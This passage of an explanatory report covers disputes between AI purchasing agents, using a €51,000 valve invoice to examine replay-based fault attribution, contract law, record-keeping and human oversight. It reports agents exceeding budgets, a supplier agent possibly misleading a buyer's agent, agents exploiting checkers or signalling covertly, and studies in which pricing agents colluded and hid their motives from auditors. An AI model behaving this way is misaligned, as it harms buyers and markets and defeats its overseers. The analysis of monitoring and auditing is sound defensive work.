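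The perfect scores show only that Audita applies its definition of responsibility properly, because the correct answers follow the same definition. They don't show that two companies or a court would find the result fair. All the tests were simulations, and none involved two organisations in a commercial dispute. Each additional possible cause roughly doubles the calculation time, from about one second for eight causes to about a minute for 14.

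Du and Chen also tried a reduced version of Audita on the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun. It found the right agent in 40.8% of runs and the right step in 32.1%, about the same as the language-model judges. Audita's advantage therefore depends on replaying the exchange.

### Why replay is unreliable

An exact replay needs the same model, settings and random choices as the original run. Even running several requests at once can alter the rounding in a model's calculations and change its output, so Du and Chen ran one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't control what else the server is running.

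For such models, Audita repeats the exchange many times with and without the supposed cause, and compares how often the loss occurs. With *n* runs of each kind and an accepted error probability *α*, it reports the cause only if the observed drop exceeds the required reduction by at least 2*ε*, where

*ε* = √( ln(4/*α*) / 2*n* )

With 100 runs of each kind and an error probability of 5%, the allowance for sampling error, 2*ε*, is about 30 percentage points. Suppose the buyer's agent exceeded its limit in 80 of 100 runs with the original Offer B, and in 30 of 100 runs after the auditor moved the freight into the price field. The observed drop of 50 points would support a true reduction of at least 20 points. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the allowance falls to about 9 points, but the test takes ten times as much computation.

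This calculation is valid only if the replays use the same model and instructions as the agent that made the deal. The supplier may have changed either before the invoice arrived, in which case the replays would show how the new agent behaves, however consistent they were. Audita measures how closely the replays match the recorded actions, which can reveal a change, but the old model may no longer be available.

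When an auditor changes something the buyer's agent wrote, somebody has to work out how the supplier's agent would have replied. If the supplier's model is closed, the buyer cannot rerun that agent to find out. The buyer could substitute a different model, but models differ too much in how they negotiate for the result to be convincing. The supplier could run the test itself, but it has an interest in the result, and the buyer would have to trust that it used the original instructions.

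The buyer can avoid these problems by keeping the supplier's recorded messages unchanged and rerunning only its own agent's next reply. This narrower replay needs no help from the supplier, and it suits the valve purchase, where the companies disagree about a single reply. The buyer would have to save the model version, instructions and settings for each purchase, and use a provider that keeps old versions available until the deadline for disputing an invoice. But this replay cannot show how the rest of a negotiation would have gone.

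### Four explanations for the €51,000 invoice

The buyer's agent may have accepted Offer A, or it may have misread the price field in Offer B. The supplier's agent may have misled it, for example by writing that freight was free on orders above 500 valves. Finally, somebody may have altered one of the logs. Each explanation predicts different evidence:

| Explanation | Order entry by the buyer's agent | Messages from the supplier's agent | Replay of the buyer's reply |
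|---|---|---|---|
| It accepted Offer A | €48,000 | Two offers, with nothing misleading | The agent usually chooses Offer A |
| It misread Offer B's price field | €47,000 | Freight in a separate field | The agent chooses Offer B, but rejects it if the price field includes freight |
| The supplier's agent misled it | €47,000 | A false statement about freight | The agent chooses Offer B mainly when the statement is present |
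| Somebody altered a log | Any amount | The companies' copies may differ | Cannot detect the alteration |

The auditor should first check whether a log was altered, because an alteration can produce the same evidence as any of the other explanations. If the supplier or a transparency log received a hash of the buyer's order entry at the time, that hash would reveal any later change to the entry. The auditor should also check the supplier's log, since the supplier could have deleted the message about free freight. If the supplier's agent had signed that message, the buyer's copy would reveal the deletion.

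If the logs are intact and the order entry is for €48,000, the supplier's agent probably misinterpreted "accepted", although the buyer's agent contributed to the error by not naming the offer it was accepting.

An entry of €47,000 could come from a misreading or a misleading statement. To tell which, the auditor needs every message, including informal remarks that an A2A server may leave out of a task's history. Even if the supplier's agent made a false statement about freight, the buyer's agent may not have relied on it. If the buyer's agent chose Offer B in 90 of 100 replays with the statement and in 20 of 100 without it, the statement very probably affected its choice. If it chose Offer B equally often in both, the statement had no effect. Whether a false statement or an ambiguous field changes who owes the €3,000 depends on the law.

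The buyer's actual log contains no order entry, so an auditor could not reach this point using that log. A replay might show that the agent usually prefers Offer A, but not which offer it accepted that afternoon.

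## Who is legally bound, and what records does the law require?

Complete records could show which offer the buyer's agent accepted, but not whether the buyer has to pay. That depends on contract law, under which a message generally means what a reasonable recipient would understand it to mean. This test is harder to apply to agents, because perhaps nobody at either company read the messages, and software has no intentions for a court to examine.

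### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which 49 US states have adopted in some form, calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Ordinary contract law determines what those terms are. Under section 9, a company can prove in any manner that a message was the other side's act, for example by showing how well a security procedure works.

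In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a template that has no force until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. The Model Law's definition of an automated system includes non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, so it covers agents built on language models.

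Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that led to it. The buyer could still challenge the contract on other grounds, such as that the two sides never agreed or that the supplier misled the buyer's agent. Article 6 also allows a contract to incorporate information that changes continuously, such as a haulier's live freight tariff. An agent could therefore commit its principal to a price that nobody can calculate yet, which is another reason for the buyer to reject offers that leave a cost open.

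### Whose act is it?

Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an agent's action to a person or company. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to take it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. A buyer that uses an agent cannot avoid attribution by showing that the outcome was unexpected or that a software company hosts the agent. The buyer may have a separate claim against that company, but other law governs that claim.

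The guide explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality, which is why Article 7 never attributes an action to the agent itself. However, the article does not help establish whether a message really came from the buyer's system, so signatures and access logs are still necessary. It also does not determine who is liable, although identifying the responsible company is usually a step towards that.

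Article 8 offers limited protection against surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier may not rely on an action by the buyer's agent if both of these conditions hold:

1. The buyer could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

The article can defeat a whole contract or a single term. It covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce an unexpected result. UNCITRAL made it optional because many delegates thought existing rules on mistake could handle such cases and a special rule might interfere with those rules.

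If the buyer's agent accepted Offer B and the applicable law included Article 8, the buyer would have difficulty meeting the first condition. Zhu and colleagues found that all nine models they tested exceeded their budgets at least occasionally, so a company that relies on an instruction alone to keep its agent within budget can expect an occasional breach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about negligence. Deployed agents are known to exceed their instructions, so it argues that a deployer cannot use one agent's unpredictability to deny that the harm was foreseeable.

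The second condition would probably defeat the buyer's case anyway, because the supplier did not know about the €50,000 limit. According to the guide, participants in the drafting discussions described an unexpected action as one whose result the party would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. A bill €1,000 above a secret limit is a weak example of this. The buyer's case would be much stronger if the agent had ordered 100,000 valves for a factory that always buys 1,000.

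### Has any state enacted the Model Law?

There is no recorded enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The overview that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September does not yet have a column for it, so a state may have enacted it without appearing there, but adoption is clearly at an early stage. By comparison, UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce.

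Some states have adopted some of these rules. The Parliament of Mauritius (2026), in *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, recognised contracts between two automated systems. The act has no counterpart to Articles 7 and 8, and its rule on errors covers only a natural person who mistypes something when dealing with a machine. But it requires each party that negotiates electronically to give the other clear access to the messages containing the terms. The act takes effect on dates the government must proclaim.

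Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another route for Commonwealth countries, a template meant to help them adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting. For the next few years, though, most disputes between agents will probably fall under general contract law, which courts have rarely had to apply to dealings between two programs.

### Quoine v B2C2

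The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to keep the market supplied with orders. In April 2017, Quoine did not update this program after a password change, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped creating new orders.

Using the few prices left, the exchange's software then calculated that two customers who traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, to close their positions. The best offers came from the trading company B2C2, whose program used a preset price of about 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the ether's market value.

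Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake, and that the law does not let a seller profit from a mistake it knows about. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority asked whether the programmer had written the program knowing, or in circumstances where he should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. It considered his state of mind from the programming until the trades. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a precaution for times when data was missing, and the majority found that he had no such knowledge or intention. It also held that the customers had been mistaken about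 how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Quoine should have been free to reverse the trades. On this approach, a company cannot keep an obvious windfall merely because its trading was automated.

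The majority's test works for a program that always produces the same output from the same input, because its author chose the price or the formula. Nobody at the buyer or the supplier wrote the word "accepted" into an agent, or a rule for when to send it. The people who might count as the programmer each know something different:

- The company that developed the language model knows how it behaves in general, but knows nothing about the valves.
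- The engineer who connected the model to the purchasing system knows which checks it has to pass.
- The manager who wrote the instructions knows what the agent should try to achieve.

If the supplier's manager had told the company's agent to make freight hard to notice, a court could fairly easily apply the majority's test to the manager. That would be harder if the agent had developed the tactic by itself. The agent might have logged "the buyer has probably overlooked freight" in its reasoning, but nobody at the supplier would have known this, so the majority's test might clear the company. Lord Mance would instead ask what a reasonable salesperson would have concluded from the same messages.

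According to UNCITRAL, the Model Law's drafters discussed a suggestion to infer a company's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the company put it into operation. They included no rule on this point, so judges have to identify the relevant factors in each case. A company that wants to prove its good faith should therefore keep the instructions and settings its agent was using. Article 8 seems closer to the dissent, since its test is what the other party should have known about an action.

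### Newer decisions

Courts have begun to decide cases about AI systems, though the best-known ones do not involve two companies' agents. Blycha and colleagues cite two from 2024. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a passenger had relied on what the airline's chatbot told him about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

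Another case concerned access to websites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August 2026 a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had obtained against a shopping agent. The agent worked inside customers' accounts, and its developer had chosen not to identify it as an AI agent. The ruling does not settle when an agent's purchase binds anyone.

*Moffatt* is the most useful of these for the valve purchase. If the supplier's agent had written that freight was free on orders above 500 valves, the supplier could hardly disown the statement by blaming its software. In many legal systems, the buyer could then cancel the deal or claim damages if the statement had influenced its decision. Replaying the buyer's agent with and without the statement could help prove that influence.

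### Apparent authority

The buyer might argue that its agent had no permission to spend €51,000. If the agent were a human employee, whether the buyer was bound would often depend on apparent authority. A company is bound by an employee who exceeds a private limit if the company's own conduct gave the other side reason to believe that the employee had permission. For example, a supplier can usually assume that a company's purchasing manager may place ordinary orders.

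An agent in this legal sense has to be a person, so software cannot be one. A court may treat the program as the buyer's tool and its messages as the buyer's own, as the Model Law does. If a court applied apparent authority by analogy, the result would probably be the same, because the buyer gave its agent access credentials and used it to ask for prices, and €51,000 is an ordinary sum for 1,000 valves at the prices offered.

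The belief has to come from something the company did. A buyer gives suppliers a reason to trust its agent by publishing the agent's key on its website or paying for the agent's earlier orders. The agent's own statement that it may spend €60,000 is not enough, because the agent could have invented the figure.

A buyer has a stronger defence against an agent's overspending if the supplier has seen the limit in the agent's mandate. A supplier that has read "up to €50,000 including freight" can hardly claim that it believed the agent could agree to €51,000. Keeping the limit secret protects the buyer's bargaining position but weakens this defence. A buyer could instead disclose a ceiling somewhat above the real limit, which would guard against the largest overspends while revealing less about what the agent can spend.

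Notice also matters when the buyer has withdrawn the agent's mandate. If the supplier acknowledged the withdrawal before its ordering system accepted the agent's order, it would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority. The supplier is normally responsible for how its own systems pass on the message.

### Does the buyer owe €51,000, €48,000 or nothing?

Authority and mistake matter only if there is an agreement, and the reply "accepted" may not have created one. The nearest precedent is the English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which two merchants agreed on a cargo of cotton from a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December, and the merchants said they had meant different ones. The buyer did not have to take the cotton. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the words fitted both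 ships equally well, so there was no agreement.

For the valves, a court would look at the surrounding messages before reaching that conclusion:

| What the records show | Likely result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Offer B replaced Offer A before the reply | €51,000 | Whether the supplier made the replacement clear |
| The last messages discussed only Offer A | €48,000 | Whether both companies kept those messages |
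| Both offers were open, and nothing else pointed to either | Perhaps €48,000, perhaps no contract | Whether a supplier should assume that a buyer wants the lower total |
| The supplier had seen a limit of €50,000 including freight | Probably not €51,000 | Whether the limit makes Offer A the natural reading |
| The supplier's agent wrote that freight was free | Probably not €51,000 | Whether the buyer's agent relied on the statement |

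If there was no contract and the valves are still in their boxes, the buyer can return them. If it has installed them, it will probably have to pay a reasonable price, which might be close to €48,000. The details vary between countries, so the companies should also choose the law that governs their deals.

### What records does the EU AI Act require?

The main logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that places the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

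The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the act's list of high-risk areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products such as lifts.

An agent that buys valves for a factory falls under neither heading. The list covers areas such as employment, education, credit checks on individuals and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not ordinary purchasing. The agent could still become high-risk if it took on other tasks, such as assigning haulage jobs to self-employed drivers based on their past behaviour or assessing the creditworthiness of a sole trader.

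Even then, the logs would serve mainly to identify risks and monitor the system. Article 12 does not mention offers, totals or mandates, so a company could comply and still be unable to show what its agent bought. Six months is also short for a commercial dispute, which may reach a court years after the sale.

The Model Law does not fill this gap. Its drafters considered requiring disclosure of information about automated systems, such as operation logs, but left the matter to other law.

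Accounting law can be stricter. Section 257 of the German Commercial Code requires merchants to keep the business letters they receive, and copies of those they send, for six years. The rule probably covers offers and acceptances between agents, so a German supplier could not safely rely for its records on an A2A server that deletes finished tasks.

Rules on electronic signatures can decide who has to prove what. A qualified electronic seal is a company's counterpart to a personal signature. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, it creates a presumption that the data are intact and come from that company. If the supplier had sealed Offer B this way, anyone claiming the text was altered would have to prove it. An ordinary digital signature is also admissible as evidence, but it doesn't create this presumption.

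### What can the companies settle by contract?

Two companies can agree on rules for automated contracting without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies can add to a framework contract, or that a marketplace can include in its rules. The terms come from a collaboration between the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The draft dates from May 2026, and the institute has not approved it.

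The parties first decide which systems are eligible, either by listing specific agents, by setting technical or functional requirements, or by allowing any suitable system. Each party then warrants that its agent's settings match the contract, and agrees not to challenge a deal solely because no human supervised it. The party that uses an agent bears the legal effects of the agent's actions, with possible exceptions for unexpected outcomes.

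The draft offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome, and they lead to different results for the valves:

| Definition | Does accepting Offer B at €51,000 count? |
|---|---|
| The action falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Only if the contract contains a limit it exceeded |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected the action | Probably not, since the total is only about 6% above Offer A |
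| The action deviates from parameters the user set in accordance with the contract | Probably, even if the supplier never saw the limit |

The last definition favours the buyer, which could claim after a bad deal that the limit had been €50,000 all along. A supplier that agrees to it should require a hash of the agent's settings before each negotiation, so that the buyer cannot change them later undetected.

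The companies also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under one option, the outcome does not bind the agent's user. Under a second, the user must promptly notify the other side so that both can review the action and, if they agree, set it aside. A supplier that profits from the deal has little reason to agree. A third option lets the user accept or reject the outcome by prompt notice. This is risky for the supplier, because the buyer could keep the deal if steel prices had risen and reject it if they had fallen. Under a fourth, the user loses its right to reject the outcome if it does not give prompt notice.

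The draft does not define "prompt". For agents that agree within seconds, it could mean an hour, but the buyer here noticed the problem only when the invoice arrived. The draft also contains no terms on logs, retention, auditors or arbitration, so companies have to write these themselves. The following clauses would suit the valve purchase:

| Matter | Possible clause | Effect on the valve purchase |
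|---|---|---|
| Form of acceptance | An acceptance must be signed and contain the offer's hash and total | "Accepted" alone binds nobody |
| Whose log prevails | Terms signed by both companies come first, then receipts and entries in a transparency log; neither company can prove its case with its own log alone | "Within limit" carries no weight against the supplier |
| Retention | Both keep messages, tasks, settings and model versions until the deadline for claims has passed | The supplier cannot delete the task after delivery |
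| Lost records | The adjudicator may assume that a missing record would have hurt the company that had to keep it | Deleting a message brings no advantage |
| Access for auditors | An independent auditor may read both logs but reports only the answers to agreed questions | The supplier learns whether the agent kept to its limit, but not the figure |
| Time to cancel | Either side may cancel within 24 hours of the confirmation, and the supplier ships afterwards | A person can see the €51,000 before the valves leave |
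| Disputes | An expert decides small claims and an arbitrator decides the rest | Neither company has to publish its logs in court |

Article 7 of the Model Law would support the clause on acceptance, since it gives priority to a procedure the parties have agreed on. A clause on which party's log prevails needs an exception for fraud and obvious errors, and some courts may refuse to enforce it without one. *Quoine* shows what can happen without a rule for cancelling mistaken trades. Some algorithmic trading platforms have such rules, according to the guide to the Model Law, and Article 8 leaves them in place.

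Arbitration works well across borders because courts enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958, which nearly every state in UNCITRAL's table has joined. The arbitration clause should be in the framework contract, because if it were only in the disputed order, a company that denied the order existed could also deny having agreed to arbitrate. An arbitrator would probably cost more than the €3,000 in dispute, though, so a default rule might be more useful. For example, the companies could agree that an acceptance that fits several offers accepts the one with the lowest total.

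### RAILS: grading the evidence before payment

The companies could also make payment depend on evidence. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a clearing system that decides whether an agent has met its obligation before any money moves. It describes each deal in a record called an Obligation Object, which would contain the following for the valves:

- **Parties and agents:** the buyer, the supplier and the agents each has authorised.
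- **Task:** buy 1,000 valves from this supplier.
- **Acceptance criteria:** the evidence shows an accepted offer with a total, including freight, of at most €50,000.
- **Required evidence:** the offer, the acceptance and the delivery note, each with a permitted source.
- **Admissibility floor:** the lowest class of evidence that the clearing system may rely on.
- **Settlement policy:** pay, refuse or hold the money, depending on the decision.

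de Valois-Franklin and colleagues applied the classes of evidence to shopping websites. The labels are SELF, SIGN, WIT and REC, which correspond roughly to a party's own record, a statement the seller signed, an independent witness and the payment processor's records. A payment of any financial significance may not rest on evidence below the floor. If the floor for the valves were a signed statement, the line "offer accepted, within limit" would be inadmissible, and the system would hold the money until somebody produced a signed offer and acceptance.

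The companies would discover missing evidence within minutes, while they could still supply it. But a class describes where evidence comes from, not whether it is true or complete, so a signed offer would meet the floor even if it left freight to a separate tariff. Some classes may also be impossible to rank against each other, which *RAILS* allows for. For example, a payment processor's record is good evidence that the buyer paid €51,000 but weak evidence of what the buyer had agreed to pay.

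Clearing also does not replace contract law. If the system refused to release €51,000 and a court later decided that the buyer had accepted Offer B, the buyer would still owe the money and perhaps interest. To avoid this, the companies would have to state in their contract that nothing is due until the deal clears. There is also little evidence yet on how well the grading works. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues projected how readily purchases from each shop would clear, but they describe the projection as illustrative and not calibrated against real outcomes.

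### AULA: legal terms that software can check

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They argue that protocols such as MCP and A2A can show that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They call this the legal attribution gap.

AULA would register each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Each agent would carry a cryptographically attached "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms that software evaluates each time the agent acts. An instrument can also include the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. In the valve purchase, the supplier could look up which company answers for the buyer's agent. If a clause limited the total to €50,000, software could check it before the acceptance went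 out and block Offer B.

Such a clause is easy to check because it compares two numbers. Deciding whether "accepted" refers to Offer A or Offer B, or whether a delivery was reasonably prompt, takes judgement. A program could give a provisional answer, but a court might later disagree. Somebody would also have to keep the program's legal rules up to date for every country where the agents trade.

The gap is also probably narrower than Blycha and colleagues suggest. They consider existing legal institutions unable to manage agents, whereas UNCITRAL assumes that existing contract law can handle even unexpected actions. When a manufacturer and a supplier know each other, Article 7 or ordinary contract law already identifies who is responsible, but they lack proof of the terms. A registry would help more when an unknown agent makes an offer over the open internet, but only if the agent's owner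 has registered it.

Blycha and colleagues say AULA's limits include participants outside the framework, the drafting of the instruments and the liability that remains under common law. Their open questions include the specification of the protocols, a threat model, the basis in legislation and empirical validation. Two companies could adopt the simplest part, a machine-readable limit that software checks before each acceptance, without waiting for a registry.

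## How can people oversee exchanges that nobody reads?

A right to cancel within 24 hours helps the buyer only if somebody notices the €51,000 in time. Agents can close far more deals than staff can read, so companies need ways to oversee deals without reading every one. They can require approval for large deals, check a random sample, have software check every deal, or look for patterns across many deals.

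| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above a threshold | Large commitments, before they bind anyone | Small faults, split orders and totals that the agent got wrong | The company whose agent is about to commit |
| Random sampling | Any fault that a person would recognise, including kinds nobody foresaw | Most individual faults | Either company for its own records, or an auditor with access to both |
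| Automated checking | Breaches of known rules, in every deal | Faults outside the rules, and errors the checker shares with the agent | Either company, or a marketplace |
| Monitoring of patterns | Harm that shows only across many deals | Isolated faults | A company for its own deals; a marketplace or authority for a whole market |

### Approval above a threshold

The buyer's agent needs a person's approval to spend more than €50,000. If it chose Offer B but left out the freight of €4 per unit, it calculated a total of 1,000 × €47 = €47,000 and could accept without approval, although the full total was 1,000 × (€47 + €4) = €51,000. The threshold fails because it is applied to the agent's own incorrect total. A threshold of €45,000 would have caught the mistake, but it would also have sent Offer A and many other sound orders to a manager. A better check would use ordinary code to add up every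 cost in the supplier's offer and compare the sum with the limit.

An order can stay below the approval threshold even if its total is correct. The agent could order 500 valves twice, for €25,500 each time, and neither order would need approval. An overcharge of €20 on each of 10,000 small orders would cost the buyer €200,000 without triggering a request for approval.

People also get worse at reviewing requests as the number grows, which Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation. Reviewers start to trust the software's output instead of forming their own view, and they approve repeated requests by reflex. Over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the deals. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each deal can handle 72 in six hours. If the agents send 150 in that time, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each, but the log will still show that a person approved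 every one.

Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed the cap. They would also allocate human review by risk, so that a person checks irreversible or unusual actions but not routine ones. On that basis, a €5,000 order from an unknown supplier might need approval more than a €60,000 repeat order from a familiar one.

A company can test its reviewers by slipping deals with known faults into the queue. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 with plenty of time but only 11 of 20 on a normal day, they are probably missing faults because of their workload.

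### How many deals would a random check need?

Suppose one deal in 1,000 is faulty. If a person checks *n* deals at random and recognises every fault, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

At five minutes per deal, that is about 250 hours of work. If there are 10,000 deals in total and ten are faulty, the auditor would need slightly fewer checks, about 2,590, because no deal comes up twice. In either case the auditor will probably find only about three of the ten.

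Auditors can check a random sample of deals to estimate how common bad deals are, though they are unlikely to catch any particular bad deal this way. If they check 2,995 random deals and find no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one deal in 1,000 is faulty. A person reading the sample may also recognise a kind of fault that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, derives a related limit on detecting miscalibration, the gap between how confident a model claims to be and how often it is right. No method can detect this gap until enough cases have been checked to expect about one error among them. At an error rate of one in 1,000, that takes about 1,000 cases. The result does not apply directly to faulty deals, but these also become harder to find as agents make fewer mistakes. If one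 deal in 1,000 were faulty, 1,000 random checks would have only a 63% chance of finding a faulty one.

Wang also proves that an auditor who chooses which cases to test can measure miscalibration with fewer tests. A buyer could apply the same idea by concentrating on deals just below the limit. If one in 100 of those were faulty, 299 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The buyer should still check some deals at random, because its guess about where faults occur may be wrong.

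A clean result also goes out of date. If the supplier replaces its agent's model in November, the October sample gives little evidence about the new agent, and the buyer may not know about the change.

### What automated checkers get wrong

Software can check every deal, but rare faults make its alarms hard to use. Take a checker that catches 90% of faulty deals and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones:

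| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty deals | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound deals | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All deals | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 12 is real. A 1% false-alarm rate is realistic for simple rules, since Nian and colleagues found that their program Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls.

Even so, the checker is much cheaper than sampling. Assume that a reviewer costs €60 an hour and takes five minutes per deal, and that each fault caught saves €3,000. Reviewing 109 alarms then costs about €545 and saves €27,000, while checking 2,995 random deals costs about €15,000 and saves about €9,000. However, a reviewer who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm without reading it.

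A second checker could reduce the false alarms. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about nine alarms would remain, eight of them real. But two checkers built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, and then the second adds little. Reid and colleagues warn that a checker can also share mistakes with the agent it judges. If both leave freight out of a price, the checker will confirm the agent's error. An agent trained on the checker's scores may also learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

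Evidence on how well models judge other models' work gives little reason to expect 90% accuracy on harder questions. The judges that Du and Chen tested, for example, blamed somebody even when nobody was at fault. Wang shows why a company cannot measure a judge's reliability just by running it more times. Two agents can give identical answers with identical confidence even though one is right as often as it claims and the other is not. A judge that sees only the answers cannot tell them apart, so somebody has to supply cases where the correct answer is known.

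A buyer therefore needs to test its checker on made-up faulty deals. It cannot easily use real deals to measure how often the checker misses a fault, because only one of the 9,891 that passed is faulty, and an auditor would have to read about 9,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

The problem is smaller where the checker can look up the truth. Ordinary code can compare the total in a signed offer with the limit, and later with the invoice. A company should save its language-model checker for questions that code cannot answer, such as whether a supplier's message about freight was misleading.

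### Harm that no single log shows

All of these checks look for something wrong in a particular deal. But Reid and colleagues describe harm with diffuse causation, which comes from many individually reasonable actions and has no decisive step for an auditor to find. High prices are the best-studied example.

Suppose three valve suppliers' agents all quote about €48, although competition would normally push the price down to €43. The buyer pays about €5,000 too much for 1,000 valves. Its agent has accepted the best offer and stayed within its limit, every signature is valid, and no supplier's log contains an agreement to keep prices high. Agents might also coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary messages, but they don't need to if they can see each other's prices.

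The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, and it predates pricing by language models. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 30% of stations met that test.

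Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To separate the effect of the software, the researchers used the share of adopters within each station's brand, because a brand's head office can make adoption easier for its stations. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 9% on average. The effect depended on competition:

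| Local market | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38% higher |

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. By then, stations were more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, which made undercutting pointless. The researchers take this as a sign that the programs had learned not to compete. They stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

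The estimates changed somewhat before publication. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version that identified about 20% of stations as adopters and put the average rise at about 15%. The final paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), keeps the central result and extends it to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. The finding still depends on inferring which stations used the software.

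### Language models as price setters

Language models can reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The researchers ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. They instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they cooperate. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate.

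Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested. They were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. When the instructions only repeated that profit was important, total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

When Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced a pricing agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. An auditor could easily miss such a motive in the notes, because only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars. Asking the model would not reveal it either, since in October 2024 ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help a seller to collude.

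A newer model behaved similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, closer to the monopoly price of 1.92 than to the competitive price of 1.47.

Agents can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, a 2024 experiment, agents that sold several products divided the market between them without being told to.

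High prices are not inevitable, though. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two sellers of identical goods, where customers always buy from the cheaper one. Agents that saw a round-by-round record of recent results, including both sellers' prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, set the probability of charging each possible price. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves.

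Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine how a company deploys its agent, as well as the agent's instructions and model. For the valves, an auditor would need to know which rivals' prices each supplier's agent sees and how often it can change its own price. Neither appears in the record of a single sale. Both experiments are simple simulations with two sellers, so they show that high prices can arise without an agreement, but not how often this happens in trade.

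### Who can watch a whole market?

A large buyer can notice some patterns by itself, for example by comparing quotations with the price of steel or counting how often a supplier lists freight separately. But it cannot easily tell whether similar quotations come from similar costs or from agents that have stopped competing. A marketplace or a competition authority can compare many buyers and sellers.

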